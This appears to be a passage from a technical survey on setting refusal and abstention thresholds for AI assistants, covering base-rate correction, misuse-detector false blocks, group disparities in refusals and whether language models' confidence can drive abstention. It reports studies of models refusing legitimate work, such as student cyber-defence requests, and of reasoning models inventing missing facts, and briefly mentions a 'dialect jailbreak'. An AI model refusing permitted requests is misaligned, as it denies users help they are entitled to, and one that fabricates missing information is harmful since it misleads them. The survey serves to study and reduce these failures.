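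Scores need adjusting too. Developers often train a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and legitimate requests, because a sample with one harmful request in 10,000 would teach it little about harm. Its scores then assume that half of all requests are harmful. If the harmful share was π in training and is π′ in service, Bayes' rule turns a score s into

$$s' = \frac{\frac{\pi'}{\pi}\,s}{\frac{\pi'}{\pi}\,s + \frac{1-\pi'}{1-\pi}\,(1-s)}$$

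A score of 0.99 from a model trained on a balanced set means odds of 99 to 1. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the developer divides these odds by 9,999, which gives a probability of about 1%.

The developer can also leave the scores alone and move the thresholds. In the worked example, the assistant hands a request over when the probability of harm is above 0.0002 and blocks it above 0.8. These are the equivalent scores from a classifier with balanced training data:

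| Base rate of harm | Hand over above | Block above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.02 | 0.9975 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.99975 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.67 | 0.999975 |

In the last row, a score of 0.9999 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and a score of 0.99999 corresponds to 0.91. By the rule of three, ruling out the lower score takes about 30,000 error-free test cases at the higher one.

The correction therefore magnifies any miscalibration near the top of the scale. If only 95% of the training requests that scored 0.99 were harmful, the odds were 19 to 1 and the corrected probability is 0.2%, a fifth of the earlier figure.

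The correction also fails if harmful or legitimate requests differ in deployment from those in training. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) describes a test of one filter on two sets of harmful prompts. As the threshold increased, the share answered stayed low for AdvBench but rose substantially for the harmful prompts in XSTest, which had lower harm scores.

The developer also has to know the new base rate. If the guess is ten times too high, a small corrected probability will be about ten times too high. The developer can try to estimate the base rate from the share of requests that the filter flags. The filter above flags 0.495% of requests at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and 0.409% at 1 in 10,000. About 50,000 requests, a small sample for a large service, give an 80% chance of detecting that drop. But the drop would look the same if legitimate users had merely changed their wording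 in a way that lowered the false-block rate from 0.4% to 0.31%.

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor of this kind on language models that choose among fixed options. Over windows of 50 cases, the monitor compared how often the model predicted each option with the usual frequencies. It detected 95% to 99% of the changes in class frequencies that monitors of confidence and of input features missed. But those changes made some news topics 10 or 100 times as common as others, and harmful requests are so rare that a window of 50 would usually contain none.

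### When the kind of request changes

Prior correction doesn't help if the legitimate requests are of a new kind. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured how much this affects the false-block rate. They combined five misuse detectors with four chat models. For each of the 20 combinations, they set the threshold so that the detector blocked 5% of 200 legitimate prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. They then counted false blocks on 500 harmless prompts from each of two collections of real conversations, ToxicChat and WildChat.

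| Detector | What it examines | False-block rate on ToxicChat across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| MTK | How the prompt ranks against reference prompts, layer by layer | 11.6% to 27.2% |
| Linear probe | The model's internal representation of the prompt | 12.4% to 19.8% |
| GradSafe | Gradients, compared with those of safe and unsafe prompts | 7.8% to 30.4% |
| HiddenDetect | Hidden states | 2.6% to 9.8% |
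| Windowed perplexity | How unpredictable the text is | 12.2% to 17.4% |

On each collection, 19 of the 20 combinations exceeded 5%. A threshold set on only 200 prompts can miss its target by chance, but the researchers calculated that chance alone would rarely push the rate above 9%, and most combinations exceeded that. When MTK's threshold was set on an equally small sample of ToxicChat prompts, it produced fewer false blocks, so the source of the prompts mattered more than their number. MTK and the linear probe also used Dolly prompts as examples of legitimate text, which lowered their scores for Dolly, but the other detectors drifted as well.

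Software labeled the WildChat conversations, so some of the "false" blocks may have been correct. Still, this failure is to be expected, because the conformal methods and fixed scales in the previous section guarantee a false-block rate only for traffic like the developer's sample. An operator who planned for 50,000 false blocks per million legitimate requests would get between 116,000 and 272,000 with MTK. Thresholds carried over better between the two collections of real conversations, so a sample of real traffic from another service is probably a better starting point than a curated set.

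A model can stay confident on unfamiliar customer messages, so abstention can miss them, as it missed Rabanser and Papernot's corrupted images. In tests by Saeed and colleagues, a small language model was right on 73% of familiar tasks but on 18% of messages from bank customers, where it had to choose among 77 intents. Its ECE rose from 0.18 to 0.47. Even after fine-tuning on other tasks, it got 30% to 60% of its most confident 5% of answers wrong on these messages and on a set of financial news.

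A more careful threshold kept selective risk within the target more often but left many cases unanswered. The researchers trained a separate score to predict the model's errors and chose a threshold whose upper bound on selective risk was 10% on labelled data, including two sets unlike the main tasks. Across nine kinds of changed data and three training runs, the small model's selective risk exceeded 10% in 5 of 27 tests, against 15 of 27 when the threshold used the model's own confidence. With the separate score, the model answered 38% of the changed cases and 59% of the familiar ones. When the researchers set a 5% target and used only familiar data to choose the threshold, it answered none of the changed cases.

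### Abstaining when anything may change

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gave the first nontrivial guarantees for new traffic that may come from anywhere, even from an adversary. Its learner receives labelled training cases and unlabelled new cases. It looks for rules that give the same answers on the training data but different answers on the new cases, and it abstains where the answers differ.

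*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) guarantees that the system rarely accepts a case and gets it wrong on the new traffic, and that it rarely abstains on traffic like the training data. The algorithm repeatedly looks for regions that are much more common in the new traffic than in the old and rejects everything in them. This is a sensible way to treat a request in a cipher or language absent from the training data.

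Neither part limits how much of the new traffic the system rejects. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, bound the resulting loss. Their upper bound exceeds the one for unchanged traffic by d, the loss from one abstention, times the statistical distance between the old and new traffic. This distance is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. At a distance of 0.3 and with d = 0.2, the extra loss is up to 0.06 per request. Across a million such requests, an extra 0.06 each equals the loss from wrongly refusing 60,000 of them.

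These guarantees weaken quickly when no rule fits the data perfectly. Let η be the share of the old traffic that the system may reject. Take the single rule that does best on old and new traffic together, and let its error rates be λ_train and λ_test. Let e be the lowest error rate that any rule achieves on the old traffic alone. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that the share of new cases that the system accepts and gets wrong is at most

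$$\lambda_{\text{test}} + \frac{\lambda_{\text{train}} + e}{\eta} + \varepsilon,$$

where ε shrinks with more data. If all three error rates are 1% and the system may reject 5% of familiar traffic, the limit is about 41%. If it may reject 20%, the limit is still 11%.

That is an upper limit, so a system may do better. But Goldwasser and colleagues also found simple cases in which any such learner must have either an error rate or a rejection rate on the order of √λ_train. λ_train can't be zero for the purpose question, since people with different purposes send identical requests. Even if the best rule erred on only 1 request in 10,000, √λ_train would be 1%, fifty times the cut-off of 0.0002 in the worked example.

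The theory fits authorization somewhat better, because agents meet new environments more often than they meet users with hidden purposes. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends it to sequences of actions. The agent imitates an expert and keeps several policies that fit the same demonstrations. It continues as long as all of them would take the same next step, and stops as soon as they differ. A coding agent with demonstrations from one company's repositories would work normally in a similar repository and stop where the demonstrations no longer determine what to do. However, the guarantee covers only losses before the agent stops. An agent that halts halfway through moving a database still meets the guarantee, although the user may be worse off than if it had never started.

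### When the same words mean something else

None of this detects a change in what a request means, because the new requests look like the old ones. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied a population in which security vocabulary was entirely innocent. It tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused or gave weaker help on 12.2% of the requests. The rate was 30.5% for requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% for the rest. Among types of task, it was highest for making systems harder to attack, at 43.8%, and zero for reading logs.

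The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students stated that they were authorized, compared with 11.6% of other requests. When the researchers removed these statements from the same requests, refusals fell to 13.7%, so the statements themselves contributed to the difference, though students may also have included them mainly in more delicate requests. Campbell and colleagues see this as a failure to take authorization into account. With the wider public, though, refusing such requests more often could be justified. Suppose that 1% of people who ask such questions mean harm, and that 30% of these people claim to be authorized, compared with 5% of legitimate users. The claim then raises the probability that a user means harm from 1% to about 6%. At the competition, this probability was zero with or without the claim.

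*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar example, in which three leading models refused one request and granted another for the same actions because the preambles differed. The paper recommends judging requests by their technical content rather than their stated purpose. It proposes assessing five properties, including how often legitimate users make such a request, which amounts to estimating a base rate for each kind of request. Judging content makes decisions more consistent, but the professional and the novice still get the same answer unless something outside the message, such as user verification, distinguishes them.

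### Groups that abstention serves worse

A threshold can also work for the average user but fail a group within the same traffic. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. In each dataset, a misleading cue made the classifier worse for some groups. For example, chest tubes are a common treatment for fluid around the lung, so a classifier may rely on the tube and miss patients who have the fluid but no tube yet.

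As the classifier abstained more, its average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but its accuracy for the worst-served group rose steadily on only one, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. On that dataset, abstaining on half of all cases raised the worst-served group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. On a hair color task, the worst-served group's accuracy fell.

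The explanation lies in what the researchers call the margin. This is the classifier's confidence if its answer is right and minus its confidence if the answer is wrong. With a threshold τ, the system gives right answers where the margin is at least τ and wrong ones where it is at most −τ, and abstains in between. If F is the cumulative distribution of the margins in a group, accuracy among the answered cases is

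$$A(\tau) = \frac{1-F(\tau)}{F(-\tau) + 1 - F(\tau)}$$

Here are three invented groups whose margins follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1.

| Average margin | Accuracy without abstention | Accuracy at τ = 1 | Coverage at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

In the last group, most of the confident answers are wrong, so raising the threshold removes right answers faster than wrong ones. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad class of symmetric margin distributions, including the normal, abstaining more raises accuracy when accuracy starts above 50% and lowers it when accuracy starts below 50%. Even where abstention helped the worst-served group, it helped less than it would have in a hypothetical system that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spread its abstentions evenly across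 groups.

The student defenders could be such a group for an intent classifier that relies on vocabulary. It would be confident that their requests are harmful, so a system that asks or hands over only when uncertain would do neither for them. Jones and colleagues largely solved the problem by training classifiers to minimize error on the worst-served group, after which abstention improved accuracy for every group. But this requires group labels during training. Their measure also doesn't count the burden of abstention itself, which in the table is heavier for the groups with lower accuracy.

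### Who gets flagged or refused

Recent work suggests that wording explains much of the difference between groups in how often harmless text is flagged. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports that GLM, a language model, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When the researchers kept the sentence fixed and changed only the group, the excess fell to 3.6 percentage points. Eight of the 13 false alarms about Black people involved slurs that members of the group use among themselves.

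The people who label the training data contribute to the problem. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews studies in which classifiers marked tweets in African American English as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. When researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators were less likely to call it offensive. A classifier perfectly calibrated to the original labels would have reproduced the bias.

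Moving a single threshold up or down won't close a gap in false-positive rates between groups. *How AI Fails* (2025) plots a toxicity model's false-positive rate at every threshold, and the rate is higher for African American English than for Standard American English at all but the extremes.

Results on refusals are less uniform. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two language models to complete about 2,200 sentences on gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts began with a statement such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", and others used a dialect without naming a group. One model never refused. The other, Gemma-3-12B, refused 7.5 percentage points more often for users who claimed to be Black than for those who claimed to be White, and 1.8 points less often for those who claimed to be Singaporean. Nearly all of its 1,743 refusals were evasions, such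 as asking for the full prompt, and 38 were outright.

Haq and Saldías also describe a "dialect jailbreak" in which dialect makes the model more compliant. Their counts don't support this for African American English, which produced 116 evasions, compared with 95 for a plain prompt in standard English. Only Singaporean English produced fewer than the plain prompt, with 16. The prompts that named a group had an introductory sentence that the dialect prompts lacked, and its absence may account for most of the drop in evasions.

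The choice of model and task can affect refusal rates more than identity does. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) told 16 models to take on one of 15 identities and carry out harmless classification tasks. Across models and tasks, refusals averaged 14.7% for a Black identity and 4.2% for an able-bodied one. But when rating how offensive a text was, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time and the later Llama 3.2 3B only 0.1%. Identity generally had less effect in newer models, although refusals increased from the first to the second generation of Google's Gemma. The identities were assigned to the models rather than the users, so the results may not apply when users state their own identities.

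Haq and Saldías summarize an earlier study in which Poole-Dayan and colleagues put short biographies before exam questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B withheld information more often, and answered less accurately, when the biography suggested little education, weak English or an origin outside the United States. Because these models are now several generations old, the results don't show that a current assistant has the same pattern, but they are a good reason to test for it.

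### Calibration within groups

Multicalibration, the stricter standard that Rabanser and Papernot mention, would expose some of these errors. For a collection of groups, it requires that

$$\bigl|\,P(Y = + \mid f(X) = s,\; X \in g) - s\,\bigr| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every group } g \text{ and score } s,$$

where α is the error that the developer will tolerate. The groups may overlap, so a request can count as both "about chemistry" and "in Spanish".

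A developer can meet this standard by correcting the scores repeatedly. The developer finds a group and a score level where the average outcome differs from the score by more than α, shifts the scores of those cases by the difference, and searches again. Each correction lowers the average squared error by the squared difference times the share of traffic affected, so the process must end.

The search needs labelled cases for every combination of group and score level. In the worked example, checking the cut-off of 0.0002 took 15,000 requests, none of them harmful. Five attributes with four values each give 20 groups. Each request belongs to five of them, so one sample can serve several groups, but it must include 15,000 requests from the smallest group. If that group makes up 1% of the traffic, a random sample has to contain 1.5 million requests that score just below the cut-off. Covering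 every combination of the five attributes would mean 1,024 groups and over 15 million requests in total. For a confidence of 0.9 that an agent has understood its user, 30 cases per group may be enough, so multicalibration is far more realistic for authorization.

Calibration within each group doesn't make error rates equal, either. Suppose a system gives a score of 0.5 to 20 of 100 requests from one group and 4 of 100 from another, and half of the requests with that score in each group are harmful. All other requests score 0 and are harmless. The scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, but a threshold of 0.4 blocks 11% of the legitimate requests in the first group (10 of 90) and 2% in the second (2 of 98).

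### When users react to the threshold

The threshold can also change the user population. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats such effects as data shifts caused by deploying a model. For example, a navigation app that recommends the fastest road may fill it with traffic, so that it is no longer the fastest. The developer can retrain on the new data, but the retrained model changes the data again. Researchers in this field therefore look for models that perform well on the data that results from deploying them.

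Some users reword their requests after a refusal. If 3 of 15,000 requests just below the cut-off of 0.0002 are harmful, and 10 refused harmful users try again and land in this range, the harmful share rises to about 0.0009, more than four times the cut-off. Legitimate users also reword, which can make the wording of a request weaker evidence of intent. The student defenders would have got more help by leaving out the true statement that they were authorized. If honest users learn to leave it out, a larger share of the people who still claim authorization will be dishonest.

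Other users give up after a refusal. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured this in public chat logs, using nearly identical prompts that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. For 13 combinations of model and traffic, the study compared how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer. Refusals lowered that rate by 3 to 17 percentage points in seven combinations and had no clear effect in the other six. In one of those six, 78% of users' messages after a refusal repeated the request or pressed it further.

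With GPT-4o, a refusal lowered the share of users who sent another message by 7.6 points in general traffic and by 2.9 points in a sample with more risky prompts. This could mean that refusals are more likely to drive away ordinary users than persistent ones, but GPT-4o mini showed no clear effect in either sample. Kireyev measured only the next message, and someone who abandons a conversation may return the next day.

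If legitimate users leave for good after being refused, the base rate of harmful requests rises even with no new harmful users. Suppose a service gets 10,000 requests a week on a sensitive subject, 10 of them harmful, and wrongly refuses 20% of the legitimate ones. If a tenth of the people it wrongly refuses never return, legitimate traffic falls by 2% a week, and after a year the harmful share has grown from 0.10% to about 0.29%. A developer who corrects the scores for the new base rate will refuse more people and drive legitimate users away faster.

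The way a model refuses may slow this down. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found in a user study that flat refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial help drew the least negative. The type of response also affected participants' ethical judgments far more than the user's intent did.

Departures do the most harm to groups that the system already serves badly. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, simulated two groups of equal size that a classifier served equally well at first. Small random differences in accuracy led slightly more users from one group to leave, so the next round of training gave that group less weight and its accuracy fell further. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that in extreme cases a group can vanish from the training data. The overall error rate may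 still fall, as *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) points out, because the people who got the most wrong answers are no longer counted.

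## Experiments on whether language models' confidence can support a threshold

An assistant could use its main language model's confidence in its own answer as the score, instead of relying on a guard model. Researchers have tested this mostly on factual and mathematical questions, where they can check whether the answer is right.

### Where the signals come from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the option it picks can serve as its confidence. Free text is harder because the probability is split among many wordings of the same answer. Researchers can instead show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and read the probabilities of the letters that stand for "true" and "false". They call the result P(True). Moon (2026), in *Abstention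 Is Not Threshold Compliance*, asks the question with the two options in both orders and averages the results, so that a bias toward one letter cancels out.

Agreement among samples requires no access to probabilities. The operator has the model answer the same question several times and counts how many answers agree. Semantic entropy refines this by first grouping the answers by meaning. If a share p of the answers falls in group k, the entropy is

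$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Suppose a model answers the question "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times. If all ten answers are Canberra, in whatever wording, the semantic entropy H is 0. If eight are Canberra and two are Sydney, H is 0.50. If all ten are different cities, H is 2.30. According to *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), semantic entropy predicts accuracy on question-answering tasks better than token-level measures do.

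A model can also state its confidence by giving a number from 0 to 100 or choosing a phrase such as "almost certain". Anyone can ask for this, but the small open models in Moon's tests gave numbers close to the maximum for nearly everything.

The last signal comes from a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input. Activations are the internal numbers the model computes while processing text. Researchers label many of the model's answers as right or wrong and train the probe to predict those labels.

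| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The model's output probabilities | None |
| P(True) | The model's output probabilities | One or two short queries |
| Agreement or semantic entropy | Text only | Several more answers, and a comparison of their meanings |
| Stated confidence | Text only | One short query |
| Probe | Internal activations, and labelled answers for training | Almost none |

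A company that builds its assistant on another company's model may get only text, which rules out probes and often P(True) as well.

### Whether models act on their confidence

A signal may predict a model's errors without affecting what the model does. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested for such an effect in four phases, using 1,000 four-option factual questions. In the first phase, the models had to answer, and the researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option. GPT-4o got 63.7% right but was badly overconfident, and correcting this with temperature scaling required a temperature of 4.1. With two options, that would turn a probability of 0.99 into 0.75.

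In the second phase, the researchers added an option to abstain and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. When its confidence in the first phase was 0.1 higher, it was about 12 percentage points less likely to abstain. This effect was roughly ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its subject matter or how easily a search could find relevant facts.

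GPT-4o used its confidence poorly, though. Abstaining on more than half of the questions raised its accuracy on the rest only to 69.1%. Kumaran and colleagues report that its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. If that held for these questions, GPT-4o would have been at least 81% accurate had it answered the same number of questions but chosen the ones it was most confident about.

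In the third phase, the researchers directly changed the confidence of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model whose activations they could edit. They took 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak, and calculated the difference between the average activations of the two groups. Without any change, the model abstained on 28.2% of new questions. Adding the difference to its activations reduced abstention to 7.0%, and subtracting it increased abstention to 66.5%.

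Abstention therefore depends on something inside the model that an operator can turn up or down, but it is less clear whether this is the model's confidence in being right. The researchers chose the two groups by comparing the probability of the best answer with that of the abstention option, so their edit may partly act on a general readiness to abstain. The edit also did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. When the model answered 93% of the questions, 53.7% of its answers were right, and when it answered only 33.5%, 59.2% were right.

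The fourth phase is closest to what an operator would do. The prompt told the model to abstain if its confidence was below T%, and T ran from 0 to 100. GPT-4o abstained more as T rose, and the threshold and its own confidence had effects of similar size. The fitted chance of abstaining, for a confidence of C%, is

$$\Pr(\text{abstain}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(T - T_{50})/31}}, \qquad T_{50} = 1.8\,C - 97.6$$

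A model that followed the instruction exactly and had a confidence of 80% would always answer when T is below 80 and always abstain when T is above 80. By this formula, GPT-4o abstains 24% of the time at T = 10, 53% at T = 50 and 80% at T = 90. Its abstention rate rises with T, but far too gradually for anyone to rely on the number in the prompt.

The results also depend on the choice of models and prompts. The researchers left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions in the second phase. Gemma barely responded to the prompt used for GPT-4o, so they generated 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at T = 100. In the remaining four models, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities, but it was worse at predicting which answers were right.

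### A scoring rule with a stated threshold

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models guess because most tests reward guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that is 20% sure gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question's instructions and scoring answers according to that threshold.

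In their later version of the rule, which Moon used, an abstention earns t, a correct answer 1 and a wrong answer 0. If the model is right with probability c, answering has an expected score of

$$c \cdot 1 + (1-c)\cdot 0 = c,$$

so it should answer when c is above t. This is Chow's rule with a loss of 1 for an error and 1 − t for an abstention. The 2025 version gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an abstention, and deducts t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. It has the same cut-off, because it only subtracts t from every score and divides by 1 − t. For t = 0.75 the deduction should be 3, but the paper prints 2, which would put the cut-off at 0.67.

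An auditor can use the rule to test a model that never reports a probability. Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviorally calibrated if it gives answers in which it is at least t confident, and an auditor can check this by comparing accuracy and error rates at several thresholds. A model that never answers scores t, which provides a simple benchmark. At t = 0.75, a model that answers everything and is right 60% of the time scores 0.60, less than the 0.75 it would have scored by never answering.

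There is little evidence so far that language models obey a stated confidence threshold. Moon reports that in a case study by Kalai's group, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold t rose, but all scored below t when it was 0.75 or 0.9. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a test that told models the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0.1 to 100. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an abstention 0, the ideal confidence cut-off for answering rises from 9% to 99% over that range. The models' abstention rates and stated confidence hardly changed.

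Moon studied where models stop following instructions, using 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The questions came from two trivia datasets, TriviaQA and PopQA. Half of the prompts had an extra line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". The table shows how often the models abstained on average.

| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
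|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Adding a line that named abstention as a permitted reply greatly increased abstention, even when the prompt contained no scoring rule. Changing the threshold had almost no effect, and without the added line a higher threshold slightly lowered abstention. Someone who tested only one threshold with the added line would see 91% abstention and could easily conclude that the models were following a strict rule. Other wording changes also mattered more than the threshold. At t = 0.75, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%.

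The models' decisions on the same question were often inconsistent across thresholds. A model that follows the rule and declines a question at t = 0.5 is at most 50% sure of its answer, so it should also decline at t = 0.9. Without the extra line, the models broke this kind of constraint on 13.5% of questions on average, and one version did so on 40%. No fixed set of confidences could produce such decisions, but Moon points out that the stated threshold might itself change how confident the model is, which the experiment cannot rule out.

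A model might fail because it cannot estimate its chance of being right, or because it doesn't apply the threshold to the estimate. To separate the two, Moon gave the models the probability that their answer was correct and asked whether to submit it. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they scored 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two had to judge their own answers, with the extra line in the prompt, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed their abstention rate by only about 3 percentage points, so comparing two given numbers is evidently not their only difficulty.

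Training helped only partly. Moon trained one model, OLMo 3 7B, to answer or abstain correctly at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At a threshold of 0.3, which it had not seen in training, it answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter 0.5. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share it answered at 0.75 from 1% to over 90%. Training on four thresholds made the model answer more often at lower thresholds, as it should, but adding the same sentence still made it answer questions on which it had otherwise abstained.

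These results come from models with at most 32 billion parameters. The frontier models in Kalai's case study did respond to the threshold t, so the strongest current models may well follow a stated threshold more closely. Still, a designer who wants a threshold of 0.9 has little reason to think that writing "0.9" in a prompt will produce it.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

Alternatively, ordinary code can compare the model's confidence with the threshold. In Moon's version, the model always answers, and the system computes P(True) and shows the user the answer only if P(True) is above t. Raising t therefore cannot increase the number of answers shown. P(True) first needs recalibrating, so Moon fitted a curve that rises with P(True) and matches the share of correct answers on labelled questions. Without this step, a threshold of 0.75 scored 0.65, worse than never answering.

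The next table compares the external threshold with the models' own decisions when the prompt contained the "I abstain" line. Gains are relative to never answering, and the last column shows what a system would gain by answering exactly the questions it gets right.

| Threshold | Own decisions: answered (correct) | External: answered (correct) | Gain, own decisions | Gain, external | Largest possible gain |
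|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% (82%) | 46% (71%) | 0.025 | 0.092 | 0.237 |
| 0.75 | 9% (84%) | 17% (82%) | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.119 |
| 0.9 | 8% (81%) | 4% (89%) | −0.005 | 0.001 | 0.047 |

The external threshold is clearly better at 0.5, where it achieves 39% of the possible gain, but it achieves only 10% at 0.75 and 2% at 0.9. For these small models, the signal is therefore almost no help at strict thresholds. This is a problem for agents, which can need even stricter ones. In the earlier worked example, an agent whose mistakes are 1,000 times as bad as asking a question should act only when its confidence is at least 0.999.

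These figures also overstate how well the external threshold works, because the labels for recalibration came from the same pool of questions as the test. When Moon fitted the curve on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA at t = 0.75, the system answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than if it had never answered. When the curve was fitted on PopQA and used on TriviaQA, the system was too cautious, which did less harm. A P(True) of 0.8 apparently corresponds to a lower accuracy on PopQA, which includes questions about obscure subjects, and a developer can't detect this from the score alone. The developer therefore needs labels from the traffic the system will serve, though perhaps not many. For OLMo 3 at t = 0.75, 200 labelled questions were enough to beat never answering, but 100 were not.

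### Abstaining partway through an answer

When a model reasons step by step, its partial reasoning provides evidence about whether its final answer will be correct. Davidov and colleagues train a probe to estimate the probability of a correct final answer, V, after every token. The system stops as soon as V drops below r, the value of abstaining.

Suppose r is 0.3 and a problem has a V of 0.5 at the start. Half the time the reasoning goes well and V rises to 0.9, and otherwise V falls to 0.1. A system that decides from the question alone will answer, with an expected score of 0.5. A system that can stop midway has an expected score of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. Davidov and colleagues prove that with a perfect V, stopping midway is never worse than deciding at the start. It can be worse than deciding at a fixed later point, because reasoning that seems to be failing sometimes recovers.

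One study tested two small models, Phi-3 and Qwen2.5-Math, on school math problems and on competition problems from OlympiadBench. Phi-3 answered only 16% of the competition problems correctly. When the system abstained on 90% of them, 64% of its remaining answers were correct, compared with 34% for the best method that decided whether to abstain at the start or at a fixed point. For Qwen2.5-Math, the figures were 91% and 75%. Errors thus seem easier to detect in mathematical reasoning than in short factual answers.

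The threshold also produced close to the intended amount of abstention. The researchers split the test problems randomly in half, used one half to choose a threshold that would give a target abstention rate, and measured the actual rate on the other half. The average difference between the two rates was less than 1.2 percentage points.

This result is very weak evidence about new sources of requests. Two random halves of one test set contain the same kinds of problem, so the score that cuts off the lowest 10% in one half will cut off about 10% in the other. This would happen even if the probe output random numbers, so matching the target rate is no evidence that the scores are calibrated, or even informative. As with any fixed abstention rate, only the order of the scores matters here. Calibration matters if the operator instead sets r from the value of a fallback, and Davidov and colleagues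 found some miscalibration in every setting.

A probe trained on school mathematics ranked competition answers almost as well as one trained on competition problems, and the reverse worked slightly less well. This suggests that the ranking transfers, but the reported accuracies don't show whether a threshold set on one group of problems would give the intended abstention rate on the other. It probably wouldn't, because Phi-3 got 87% of the school problems right and only 16% of the competition ones. Tehabsim and colleagues found the same kind of shift in the false-block rates of misuse detectors when they moved from curated prompts to real conversations.

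One experiment tested the method outside mathematics, on prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations. The method eliminated toxic answers by abstaining on 30% of the prompts, while the best alternative had to abstain on 60%. However, the probe predicted what the model would write and did not estimate what the user wanted.

### Reasoning training and questions without an answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that had no correct answer, or none that the model could know. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't stated. The model should point out that the weight is missing or ask for it. The benchmark combines 20 datasets, and one of its six categories covers questions where the user's intent is unclear.

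Larger models were barely better at abstaining than small ones, and training models to reason made them worse at it. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from and found that abstention had dropped by 24% on average. It fell even on mathematics and science problems, the subjects of the reasoning training. When a question lacked necessary information, the reasoning models often invented it and gave a definite answer. Letting one of them reason at greater length raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

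The likely cause is that this kind of training rewards correct final answers to problems that have one, so a model never gains by pointing out that a problem is incomplete. The researchers saw the same effect in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published a version after each stage of training. Its abstention generally improved through the earlier stages but fell after the last one, which rewarded answers that a program could check.

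*AbstentionBench* found that the models expressed uncertainty more often in their reasoning than in their final replies. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concludes that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. If so, a threshold on internal signals could catch cases where the final answer shows no doubt. A system prompt listing when to abstain helped, which fits Moon's finding about naming abstention as an option.

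These numbers are approximate because a small language model decided which replies counted as abstentions, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The counting method also mattered in Moon, where two methods gave abstention rates of 20% and 1% for the same reasoning model. *AbstentionBench* tested GPT-4o and o1, which are now old, and compared the effect of reasoning training on two pairs of open models, so the size of the drop may be quite different in current assistants.

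### From correct answers to users' intentions

Nearly all of these experiments measure confidence that an answer is correct. Kalai and colleagues explicitly leave out errors about what the user meant. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning land lines, and the model answers about cellphones. Nobody can identify this error from the question and the answer alone.

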